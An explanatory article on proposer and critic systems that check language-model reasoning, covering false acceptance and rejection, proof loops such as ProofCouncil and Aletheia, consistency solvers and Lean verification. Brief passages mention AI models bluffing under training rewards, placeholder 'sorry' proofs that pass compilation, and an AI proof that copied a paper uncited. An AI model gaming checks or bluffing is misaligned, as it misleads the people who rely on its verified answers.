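# Proposer and critic systems for checking language-model reasoning, and the false security of weak verifiers

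## What proposers and critics are, and the two ways a critic can be wrong

A proposer and critic system is a way to get more reliable answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One process, the proposer, drafts an answer, which may be a solution to a mathematics problem, a piece of code, a proof or a forecast. A second process, the critic, examines the draft before anyone accepts it. Developers use these systems because a model's wrong answers can look much like its right ones, and because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

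A well-known puzzle illustrates the two jobs of proposing an answer and checking it. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat's price is $1.00 higher than the ball's. The puzzle asks for the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which is 10 cents too much, so the checker rejects that answer. The right answer is 5 cents, since $0.05 and $1.05 add up to $1.10. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) uses the puzzle as one of three items in a test of whether people reconsider their first answer.

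Whether someone catches the wrong answer depends on which check they run. Frederick's check subtracts the ball's price of 10 cents from the bat's price of $1.00, which gives a difference of only 90 cents instead of the required $1.00. But a person could instead add the two prices, get $1.10 as the problem requires, and stop there. The arithmetic in that check is correct, but the wrong answer passes because the check covers only one of the problem's two conditions.

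People are poor at checking this answer. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, gives Frederick's early counts: 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong. Kahneman concluded that they had not checked at all. Frederick and Andrew Meyer later tested that explanation in a set of 59 studies, and it looks incomplete. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a blog post with long extracts from their paper, warning people that many get the problem wrong raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 23%. Telling people that 10 cents was wrong added about 20 percentage points, but many still failed. When respondents were invited to consider the correct answer, 31% gave it, and when they were told the answer and asked to enter it, 77% did. The studies paid nothing for a right answer, and some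 of the remaining 23% may have been joking. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) raises that possibility but mostly dismisses it.

Meyer and Frederick themselves suggest that people do check, but only approximately, and so accept an answer that is nearly right. Some algebra shows why such a checker would struggle with the puzzle. If the total is T and the required difference is D, the quick answer prices the ball at T − D and the bat at D. The actual difference is then 2D − T, which is T − D too small. At the original prices, that is 10 cents short of the required dollar. If the total stays at $1.10 but D shrinks to 10 cents, the same shortcut prices the ball at $1.00 and the bat at 10 cents, which is obviously wrong. As the approximate-checking account predicts, solution rates rose from 14% to 57% when Meyer and Frederick reduced the price difference.

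### Fast and slow thinking

The idea of pairing a quick drafter with a slower checker owes much to dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories that developed in the 1970s and 1980s, partly through the work of Jonathan Evans. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, set out the version closest to a proposer and critic. In their account, rapid, autonomous Type 1 processes produce a default response, which slower Type 2 reasoning may then replace. They define Type 2 as reasoning that requires working memory and lets a person think about hypothetical situations. It is usually slower, but they don't treat speed as part of the definition.

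Kahneman popularized the theory under the names System 1 and System 2. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he writes that System 1 keeps generating suggestions and System 2 normally adopts them with little or no change. In this field's terms, System 1 is a prolific proposer and System 2 is a lenient critic. Kahneman adds that System 2 cannot always prevent an error, because it "may have no clue to the error."

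AI researchers took the picture over quite directly. Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, who built a system in which a logic program filters a language model's sentences, began by giving the bat-and-ball puzzle to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It answered 10 cents. With the total changed to $1.20 it answered 20 cents, and with $1.70 it answered 70 cents, so it was apparently subtracting a dollar each time. That result is now history. GPT-3.5, the next generation, wrote out the equation and got 5 cents in the example that *Machine vs. human, who makes a better judgment on innovation?* reproduces. (The puzzle is famous enough that a model may also have met the solution in its training text.)

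Many psychologists doubt that the human mind really contains two systems. Some argue that a single kind of process can explain the same data. Others object that the features said to mark each system (fast, unconscious and associative against slow, conscious and rule-based) do not reliably occur together. Evans and Stanovich concede much of this. Both have stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2, since the first covers many different systems, and both reject the assumption that fast thinking causes errors and slow thinking produces correct answers. They still defend a difference in kind between the two types of processing. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, replies that their model looks much like the single-process account they oppose. *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) defends dual-process theory against two newer critics, Melnikoff and Bargh, arguing that they attack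 a whole class of theories rather than any particular one.

The evidence on correct answers matters more for anyone borrowing the idea. If slow thinking worked as a critic, most right answers to puzzles like this one should come from people who first thought of the wrong answer and then corrected it. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* summarises experiments in which people answer quickly and then get time to reconsider. The great majority of those who end up right were right at the start. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews several fields and finds no solid basis for claiming that fast thinking cannot produce certain kinds of answer. Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, notes that Meyer and Frederick are not persuaded for their own puzzle, though the disagreement there is about how often, and how, people get it right without reflection.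 Frederick's 2005 paper contains a small piece of evidence for their side. In the margins of the test sheets, people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, but never 5 cents next to 10 cents.

The answer of 10 cents may not be an intuition. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* argues that it is a mistaken calculation, because a vague hunch would not lead most people to exactly the same figure. On that view, neither process has the fixed role of censoring the other, and the two probably supervise each other. Kahneman describes the two systems as "fictitious characters" that make his account easier to follow, and never claimed that they were parts of the brain.

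### Two roles, often one model

Someone can build a proposer and a critic without settling any of this, because in AI the two are defined by their roles. The proposer is whatever process drafts an answer; papers also call it a generator, solver, author or prover. The critic examines a draft and gives a verdict on it, usually with reasons. Verifier is a broader term for anything that accepts or rejects an answer, including a language-model critic, a program that runs tests on code, a proof checker, and the two lines of arithmetic that showed the ball doesn't cost 10 cents.

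The two roles can belong to separate components. Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* describes IBM's SOFAI design, in which a fast solver always answers first and a separate module accepts the answer, asks for a revision or passes the problem to a slower solver. Very often, a single model plays both parts under different instructions. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write a solution, check it step by step for the first mistake, and rewrite from that point. Kahneman's book starts from the premise that people recognise others' mistakes more easily than their own, and it isn't clear that a model rereading its own draft gets that advantage.

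Speed doesn't reliably distinguish proposers from critics. Zheng and colleagues compare the usual critics of the time, which gave quick verdicts, to System 1, and they wanted slower ones. Proposers have slowed down too. Current reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they recheck steps and abandon lines that fail while they are still drafting, so their drafts are "fast" only if the check that follows is slower. A separate critic may receive a draft that has already survived several rounds of self-checking, and may use less computation to review it than the proposer used to write it. Slowness doesn't make a critic reliable, either. *Metareasoning* points out that people's deliberate thinking also produces biased answers when it applies the wrong operation.

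Two properties that a critic can look for need exact definitions:

- **Logical consistency** is the property of a set of statements that can all be true together. "The ball costs 10 cents", "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" and "together they cost $1.10" are inconsistent as a set of three, yet any two of them are consistent, which is why a check that leaves one out can pass.
- **Coherence** is the property of a set of stated probabilities that fit some single probability distribution. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of no rain is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100%. Nye and colleagues use the word more loosely, for text that makes sense as a whole.

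Consistency and coherence do not guarantee truth. A set of false statements can be consistent, and a forecaster in a desert who gives a 99% chance of rain and a 1% chance of no rain is coherent, though probably wrong.

### The four outcomes of a check

A draft is either correct or wrong, and a critic either accepts or rejects it, so a check has four possible outcomes. The table gives made-up numbers for 100 drafts, of which 60 are correct.

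| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is correct | 54 (correct acceptance) | 6 (false rejection) | 60 |
| Draft is wrong | 10 (false acceptance) | 30 (correct rejection) | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Both rates are necessary because a critic that approves everything has a false rejection rate of zero but a false acceptance rate of 100%, and one that rejects everything has the reverse. Accuracy alone (84 right verdicts out of 100 in the table) doesn't show which error a critic tends to make.

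Papers use different names for these quantities, which makes them easy to misread. The false acceptance rate is often called the false positive rate, or reported as one minus the true negative rate. Zheng and colleagues score their critic as a detector of errors, so their "recall" is the share of wrong drafts it catches (30 of 40 in the table, or 75%), which equals one minus the false acceptance rate. Their "precision" is the share of rejected drafts that were wrong (30 of 36). Precision more often means the share of accepted answers that are correct (54 of 64 here).

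The two errors also have different consequences. After a false rejection, the system does extra work on an answer that was already right and may replace it with a worse one, but someone reading the logs can at least see that there was a dispute. After a false acceptance, the process stops and the wrong answer goes out as approved, with nothing in the record to distinguish it from the 54 correct ones.

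Most experiments judge correctness only by comparing the final answer with a known solution. Someone who reaches 5 cents by halving 10 cents for no reason therefore counts as correct, and a critic's objection to the reasoning counts as a false rejection. When Zheng and colleagues assembled their training data, they assumed that a right final answer meant every step was right, and they threw out critiques that found fault with such solutions. This assumption is practical when nobody has graded the steps by hand, but it isn't always true.

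Zheng and colleagues' own worked example shows the opposite mismatch, in which the critic reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason. The problem asks for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The draft reasons that such a sum is a multiple of 3, so the number being cubed must be too, and that the smallest candidate is 6, which gives 216. The last step is wrong, because 3 is smaller than 6 and its cube, 27, equals 8 + 9 + 10. The critic instead rejects the step before, claiming that a cube can be divisible by 3 when the number itself is not, which is false because 3 is prime. The revision then tries the cubes in order and finds 27. They present this as a successful correction, and it would count as a correct rejection in the table, but a critic that objects to valid steps will sometimes do so when the draft is right.

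A weak verifier accepts wrong answers so often that its approval is little evidence that an answer is correct. Strong verification is a check that takes more time or resources and that people treat as settling the matter, such as expert review or a formal proof of the right statement. Most language-model critics do not meet that standard, and a system built on one can disappoint its users in two ways.

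In a stalemate, the proposer and the critic cannot satisfy each other, so the loop ends or keeps running without an accepted answer. Designers usually limit how long this can continue. Zheng and colleagues allow eight revisions in a row before restarting from the first draft. After eight restarts, the system returns its answer even if the critic has not approved it.

The other is false security, which means having more confidence in an answer than the check it passed justifies. It is harder to notice because everything appears to have worked. Frederick found something like it among people who took the 2005 test. Those who answered 5 cents guessed that 62% of others would solve the puzzle, while those who answered 10 cents guessed 92%, presumably because they saw no way to get it wrong.

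## How the loop runs from first draft to accepted answer

Most proposer and critic systems run a version of the same loop. Neither the proposer nor the critic has an answer key, so the critic can work only from the problem, the draft and whatever else the designers give it.

1. Draft. The proposer receives the problem and writes a first answer. In some systems it also rereads and improves that answer before the critic sees it.
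2. Critique. The critic receives the problem and the draft, but usually not the long working behind the draft. It returns a verdict and, in most systems, a written list of faults.
3. Revise. The proposer receives its own draft and the critic's report. It repairs the faults, tries another approach, or rewords a passage that the critic misread.
4. Check again. The critic receives the new draft. Depending on the design, it also has its earlier reports, or it starts with no history.
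5. Accept, stop or abstain. The system accepts a draft that passes the required number of checks. If it first reaches a limit on rounds, time or money, it either returns the last draft unapproved or abstains, which means giving no answer.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until step 5 ends the loop.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a fairly simple version, which they tried on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. A model writes a proof and is then asked to improve it. They added the second request partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models they used, could use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) to think about a single request, and it nearly always ran out before it had finished. The critic then goes through the proof step by step and writes a "bug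 report", but is told not to repair anything. An optional further step reviews the report and deletes unfounded objections.

The loop accepts a proof only if it passes the critic five times out of five. Suppose the critic accepts 25% of wrong drafts and rejects 10% of correct ones, as in the made-up table above. If the five checks were independent, a wrong draft would pass them all about once in 1,000 attempts (0.25⁵), and a correct draft would pass 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The rule therefore produces far fewer false acceptances but many more false rejections, which the loop can tolerate because a rejected draft goes back for another round. The independence assumption is doubtful, since a model that reads the same proof five times under the same prompt may miss the same flaw each time. Huang and Yang think a few extra runs would very likely catch a serious error, but they did not measure this.

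According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which reran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a run ends without a solution after ten failed checks in a row, and no run goes beyond 30 iterations. Up to 100 runs proceed in parallel until at least one returns a solution. This helps on hard problems, but each extra run is another chance for the critic to accept a wrong proof.

### Choices in the design

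A verdict alone is enough for choosing among finished drafts, but revising a draft also requires a description of its faults. Huang and Yang's critic sorts faults into two kinds. A critical error breaks the argument, so the critic skips the steps that depend on it and checks the rest. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument, so the critic notes it, treats the step as true and continues checking. One report can therefore cover a whole proof, whereas the critic that Zheng and colleagues trained looks for the first mistake. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), which deals with translating research mathematics into computer-checkable form, the critic asks questions instead. The proposer answers them from the source paper and rewrites the relevant passages, until the critic has no more questions or the loop reaches the maximum number of rounds.

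Written criticism can also lead a proposer to revise reasoning that is already sound. Huang and Yang found that their critic sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would consider gaps, so they added the review of the bug report.

The verifier can be a program. *LAMP* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One component plans a strategy and another turns it into Lean code. If the code fails, the second component tries again, and after a set number of failures the planner supplies a new strategy. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and a proof containing only that word compiles without an error, so LAMP's acceptance test also searches the text for the word.

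Designers also choose whether the critic judges each step or the answer as a whole. A critic that checks every step is less likely to miss a weak one, but if it is strict, it may flag the wrong thing. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested such a critic, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on two proofs of the same problem by Google DeepMind's Aletheia, one valid and one invalid. The invalid proof contained a well-hidden error, but it also left out an assumption that specialists take for granted in that setting, and a critic could easily flag that omission instead. The researchers wrote the assumption into the text and cut a second argument that relied on the first, to test whether their critic could find the real error.

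The whole answer still has to be judged, because a series of valid steps can prove something other than what the problem asked. This happened in the second test run by First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes one submission that proved a weaker theorem than the one posed. The referees also noticed that AI proofs tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes with a remark that it follows from "standard arguments". An error in that step can invalidate a proof even when nearly every other step is sound.

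Some larger systems check intermediate claims one at a time and keep the approved ones for later use. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes one such system, Danus, in which parallel workers share a graph of facts and an independent language-model critic reviews each entry. The workers avoid proving the same claim twice, but if the critic accepts even one false claim, the error could spread to every proof that uses it.

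A system can also write many drafts and keep the best, instead of revising one. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, did this with the 2025 Olympiad problems. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and picked one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%, Grok-4 21% and GPT-5 38%, whereas Huang and Yang solved five of the six problems with each of these models in their loop. They had found the first drafts they sampled to be poor, which would explain much of the difference, since a system can't pick a good proof if none of the 32 is good. But the loop also gave the models more thinking time on each proof, so the improvement may not all come from criticism. The loop also helped on a 2025 competition for university students, where MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and it scored 94.5%, against 57.7% for the model alone.

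In *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), a system that designs algorithms and proves results about them needed about ten rounds of revision and close to a million tokens for nearly every result. The system's critic is a panel of reviewers with different briefs, who tended to catch different faults: gaps in proofs, errors in code, results that weren't new, and weak evaluations.

The last choice is whether the critic should remember earlier rounds. A critic with memory can check whether the proposer dealt with its objections, and it is less likely to change its demands from one round to the next. A critic without memory isn't influenced by its earlier judgments of the proof. ProofCouncil uses both kinds of critic.

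### ProofCouncil

ProofCouncil, a system for research mathematics built by a team centred on ETH Zurich, took part in First Proof's second test in spring 2026. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) publish the system's prompts, which show what each component receives. The proposer, which they call the author, and the critic are both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Each can search the web and run code.

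The proposer keeps three files: the proof, a bibliography, and research notes with ideas, partial results and dead ends. In each round it receives the current files, the critic's latest report, any formatting errors and a running total of the money spent. It then edits the files, writes a short summary of its thinking and declares whether the proof is ready.

The critic receives the files and the summary, with instructions to write a strict referee's report. It must go through the proof paragraph by paragraph, look up cited results, and end with one line declaring the answer ready or not ready. Each new draft goes into the same conversation, with an instruction to reread the whole proof and not assume that the revision has settled earlier concerns. The system resets the critic every three rounds, so the conversation never includes more than two earlier rounds.

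If the critic with memory approves a draft, the system calls a fresh critic. The fresh critic sees the problem and the three files but not the proposer's summary of its latest thinking. It still isn't completely independent of the proposer, because the files include the research notes. The system accepts the proof only if both critics approve it and the proposer has declared it ready. Otherwise the loop continues until it reaches its limit on rounds, money or time. The system then returns the latest draft anyway. The proposer is prompted to end an incomplete draft with a list of the open gaps.

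The proposer can also ask a compute agent or a council for help, and it used each in more than half of the rounds during development. The compute agent, a coding program with specialist algebra software, tests concrete claims. On several problems in the First Proof test, it found counterexamples to claims that the proposer was relying on. A counterexample is better than a critic's opinion because anyone can check it. The compute agent was less useful when the proof needed a new strategy. The council consists of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of GPT-5.5 Pro. Each member answers the proposer's question separately and is prompted for ideas rather than verdicts. Although ProofCouncil uses models from three companies, only GPT-5.5 Pro decides whether a proof passes.

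Problem 10 of the test was to prove that certain von Neumann algebras, algebras of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, have a property called proper proximality. The critic with memory approved the draft in seven rounds, and the fresh critic rejected it every time. The human referees agreed with the fresh critic. They thought the approach was right but the proof incomplete, and one estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix it. Without the fresh critic, ProofCouncil could have presented the problem as solved.

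It isn't clear why the fresh critic did better. A critic that has watched the proposer answer its objections may start to check whether they have all been answered instead of whether the proof is complete. But the fresh critic also hadn't seen the proposer's summary, and any second reading is another chance to notice a flaw. One problem in one run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The checks also failed elsewhere in the test. A critic accepted a flawed proof of problem 8, and on problem 3 the critic never approved a proof that the referees passed.

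### What the loop costs and what it adds

At least two expert referees graded each First Proof solution. A solution passed if they found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. ProofCouncil completed nine of the 10 problems, at an average cost of about $350 each, and passed on six. It submitted nothing for problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's service. The organisers also tested a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, which passed on four of the same nine problems for about $12 each, and on problem 6 as well. The table gives the decisions and costs that Abouzaid and colleagues published.

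| Problem | Single query | Cost | ProofCouncil | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minor revisions | $13 | minor revisions | $49 |
| 2 | minor revisions | $12 | minor revisions | $86 |
| 3 | reject | $16 | minor revisions | $712 |
| 4 | reject | $10 | reject | $951 |
| 5 | reject | $11 | essentially flawless | $313 |
| 6 | essentially flawless | $11 | no submission | not logged |
| 7 | essentially flawless | $13 | essentially flawless | $44 |
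| 8 | reject | $14 | reject | $321 |
| 9 | minor revisions | $8 | minor revisions | $36 |
| 10 | major revisions | $8 | major revisions | $673 |

ProofCouncil spent $215 in total on the four problems that both systems solved. It spent $2,970, or 93% of its total cost, on the five that the single query failed, and passed two of them. On problem 10, it spent $673 and got the same grade as the single query did for $8. Harder problems cost more because the loop stops early when its critics approve and keeps running when they don't. Schmitt and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro review the logs of their development runs, and it found that the proposer often kept patching one fault without getting closer to a complete proof.

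Two extra passes on ten problems, with one run per system, could be partly luck. The same test included a harness (code that calls a model many times) from the University of California, Los Angeles, that was also built on GPT-5.5 Pro. It cost $4,799 and passed on the same five problems as the single query, which cost $117 in total. More calls to the same model are evidently not enough on their own, and the details of the loop probably matter a good deal.

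A solution that passed could also still draw serious complaints. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed a published paper line by line in places, down to its labels, without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this. The critic's prompt told it to validate cited results, but checking a proof's citations won't reveal a missing one.

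Schmitt and colleagues developed the system on 30 open problems from working mathematicians, at a cost of about $213 per attempt. The mathematicians reviewed 21 outputs and judged 5 to be complete solutions and another 2 promising. Eight contained useful partial progress, 4 had no apparent errors but made little headway, and 2 solved an easier problem than intended. The team changed prompts and fixed bugs between runs, so these figures come from a system still under development.

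In October 2026, with newer models and ten new problems, First Proof (2026) credited ProofCouncil with 9 correct solutions for $1,888 in total, and a single query to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 7 for $36. ProofCouncil had also switched to GPT-6 Astra, along with newer Claude models and others listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). The loop still solved more problems, but it cost about 52 times as much as the single query, up from 27 times in the spring. The single query to the new model solved more problems than the loop had in the spring, for about a hundredth of the price, although the two sets of problems may not be equally hard. A harness built around Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

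### Aletheia and the option of not answering

Google DeepMind's Aletheia runs a similar loop, but the loop more often ends without an answer. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes the system's three parts, a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini. The loop continues until the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a set limit.

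They separated the verifier because they noticed that the model, when given suitable prompts and a finished answer without the thinking that had produced it, could find flaws it had missed while writing. They offer two possible explanations. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion look likely by appearing to support it. If the second is right, a critic can do better without that train of thought.

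QED, another proof system, also separates the two roles, because its developers found that a shared context led to circular reasoning. *QED* (2026) reports that its critic, running on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and that experts agreed with all 17. The paper calls this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but the figure measures precision, because it counts only accepted proofs. The result is good, but the sample is small. A critic whose approvals were wrong 16% of the time would still get 17 in a row right about once in 20 tries.

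Feng and colleagues tested Aletheia on 30 Olympiad-level problems. It returned solutions to 29 and scored 96% on those. It also beat Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model without Aletheia's loop, at every level of computation they tried. That is better evidence for the loop than a comparison with a single query that used little computation, although they could not control exactly how much computation Aletheia used. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and a little over 82% of those answers were correct. So it solved roughly half the exercises, and nearly one in five of the answers its verifier approved were wrong.

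They regard the fact that the system sometimes gives no answer as one of its main strengths, because mathematicians have little time to check AI proofs and many would prefer fewer, more reliable ones. First Proof took a similar approach in its October test, introducing negative marks so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer.

Aletheia attempted First Proof in February 2026, on the project's first set of ten problems. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the system, A and B, on different Gemini models. Both versions answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts the team consulted judged at least one of the two answers correct, though they split five to two on problem 8. Taken separately, version A was right on four problems and version B on five. The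 combined score of six is not comparable with ProofCouncil's six, because the problems and graders were different and the team counted the better of two attempts.

Every output also had to pass a check by Gemini 3 Deep Think, which labelled each solution correct, wrong or fixable and rewrote the fixable ones. It rejected a solution to problem 3 from version B that would otherwise have gone forward. Version A's proof of problem 7 relied on a rule about symmetries without establishing the finiteness condition that the rule requires. Gemini labelled this proof fixable and rewrote it, but the experts found the rewritten version critically flawed.

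## Checking a draft for logical consistency

A language-model critic gives an opinion about a draft. A program can sometimes give a firmer answer to a narrower question, such as whether the draft's statements can all be true together. The program needs those statements in a form it can process, plus rules about what can't be true at once. Finding conflicts is then routine. Most failures start earlier, when a person or a model writes down the statements and rules.

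### A program that keeps track of a story

Nye and colleagues built an early system of this kind in 2021, with GPT-3 as the proposer. They first tried it on very simple stories about people who walk between rooms and carry things. In one story, Daniel goes to the garden, Mary travels to the office and Daniel grabs the apple. The system then adds a sentence as follows:

1. GPT-3 proposes a sentence, such as "Mary dropped the apple there."
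2. GPT-3 receives a different prompt, with a few worked examples, and translates the sentence into a command: drop(Mary, apple).
3. A small program, the "world model", compares the command with its record of the story. Daniel is holding the apple, so Mary can't drop it, and the program rejects the sentence.
4. GPT-3 proposes another sentence, and the steps repeat until one passes. "Daniel went to the patio" would pass, and the program would then move both Daniel and the apple to the patio.

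The world model takes fewer than 200 lines of Python. It allows a person or an object to be in only one place at a time, and an object to have only one holder. Nobody can go to a room they are already in, or pick up something that is in another room. A dull or pointless story passes as long as it obeys these rules. Across 50 stories, the program still rejected 53.1% of GPT-3's sentences, and every story needed at least one replacement.

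Nye and colleagues also used 200 questions about where objects were at the end of a story. GPT-3 alone answered 29.0% correctly, and the combined system answered all of them. In the combined system, GPT-3 only translated the sentences and the question, and the program worked out the answer, so this isn't quite a result about criticism. It shows that the translation was reliable on sentences this simple, and that the rules covered everything the questions needed. We can infer little about current models from GPT-3's score on such stories. In another version, a neural network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another picked the best of GPT-3's answers, which raised the score only to 32.5%.

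Stories about families were harder, because people had written the originals in ordinary English. Here the proposer was a smaller model trained on such stories, and the rules covered relationships between parents, children, siblings and spouses. When the model continued a story from its first sentence, 36.4% of the stories were free of contradictions. With up to ten attempts at each sentence, the share rose to 93.5%. Both figures count only the contradictions that the program could find, so Nye and colleagues also asked people to choose between a rejected sentence and its replacement. People preferred the replacement about 80% of the time.

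The neural judge did much worse on this test. People preferred its replacements 51% of the time in one condition and 58% in the other, results that could be due to chance. Yet the judge classified all the stories it had checked in one condition as free of errors.

The check can fail when a family rule is missing or too simple. The system ignored any relationship that wasn't on its list, such as "Mark is Mary's friend", so a story in which Mark and Mary are old friends who have never met would pass. Other rules were too strict. A spouse's child counts as one's own child, and a parent can't be an uncle, so the program rejects "Allan and his uncle Robert" if Robert is married to Allan's mother. These two rules are usually right, but they would reject the plot of *Hamlet*, in which Hamlet's uncle marries his mother. Nye and colleagues recommend the method for tasks where a few important constraints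 are easy to write down, and they warn that strict rules can do harm if they encode cultural assumptions.

### Choosing which statement to give up

When a new sentence contradicts a story, the system can discard the new sentence, but when answers to separate questions contradict each other, there is no order to determine which one to discard. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021. Macaw answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" At least one of these answers must be wrong, but logic alone can't show which.

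*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) uses a solver to decide which of a model's answers to keep and which to reverse. It stores the answers as "beliefs" and gives each one a penalty for reversing it, based on the model's confidence. Breaking a rule such as "if X is a bird, X has feet" also carries a penalty. The solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, a problem called weighted MaxSAT.

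This example uses three statements: a sparrow is a bird, a sparrow has no feet, and anything that is a bird has feet. The third is a rule, and breaking it adds a penalty of 1.0. The table gives the total penalties for two made-up sets of confidences in the other two statements.

| Final answers | Total penalty if confidence is 0.9 in "bird" and 0.6 in "no feet" | Total penalty if confidence is 0.6 in "bird" and 0.7 in "no feet" |
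|---|---|---|
| A bird, with feet | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Not a bird, no feet | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A bird, no feet (breaks the rule) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Not a bird, with feet | 1.5 | 1.3 |

If the model is more confident that a sparrow is a bird, the solver reverses "no feet" and ends up with the truth. If it is slightly more confident that a sparrow has no feet, the cheapest change is to reverse "bird". The solver then discards the true answer and keeps the false one. The result, a sparrow that isn't a bird and has no feet, is perfectly consistent and entirely wrong. (The solver uses the confidences only as penalties and never tests whether they are coherent, so they might even allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.)

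Kassner and colleagues saw both outcomes with Macaw. The model had answered that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver correctly rejected "vertebrate". But the solver also reversed the model's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Rats have tails and, according to the model's answers, catch mice. Several weak rules connected such facts with being a cat, and together they outweighed a strong rule against it.

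On balance, the solver made the answers much more accurate and consistent. Kassner and colleagues tested it on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, using 2,612 rules. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the system accepts. The solver raised F1 from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100. It also raised consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed, from 72.5% to 96.0%.

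The gain in accuracy probably comes partly from Macaw's tendency to accept false statements. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules such as "nothing is both a dog and a bird" are good at removing false positives, so a model with different faults might gain less.

People had to collect those rules by hand. Mitchell and colleagues instead used a second model to estimate whether two answers contradict each other or one implies the other. In their example, a model's most likely answer to both "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi. The second model detects the conflict, and the solver correctly changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul. Changing the answer for Georgia to Kabul would also have removed the conflict, and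 only the first model's confidence in its answers favours the correct change.

The estimated rules raised F1 for the smaller of two Macaw models from 83.1 to 91.4. The hand-collected rules produced slightly more consistent answers (93.4% against 92.0%) but less accurate ones, with an F1 of 86.2. With the larger Macaw model, the estimated rules did better on both consistency and F1.

### Formal proof as the strict case

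Rules about animals have exceptions, so Kassner and colleagues let the solver break them for a penalty. Mathematics allows a much stricter check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A Lean file contains a formal statement and a proof of it. A small program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. It would reject a kind of AI proof that the First Proof referees often saw, in which a remark about standard arguments replaces the hardest step.

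The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, after finding it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros have real part 1/2, except the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

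People can know that the proof is correct without reading its 17 million lines, but someone still has to read the short formal statement and the definitions it depends on. If the statement had left out the exception for the known zeros, it would have been false. If the definition of the zeta function had been faulty, the statement might have been true for some trivial reason, and a valid proof of it would have shown nothing about prime numbers.

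The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Lean's users and developers certified the proof the day after the release. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. But the claim that Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis rests on the judgement of human experts in Lean and number theory who had examined it carefully.

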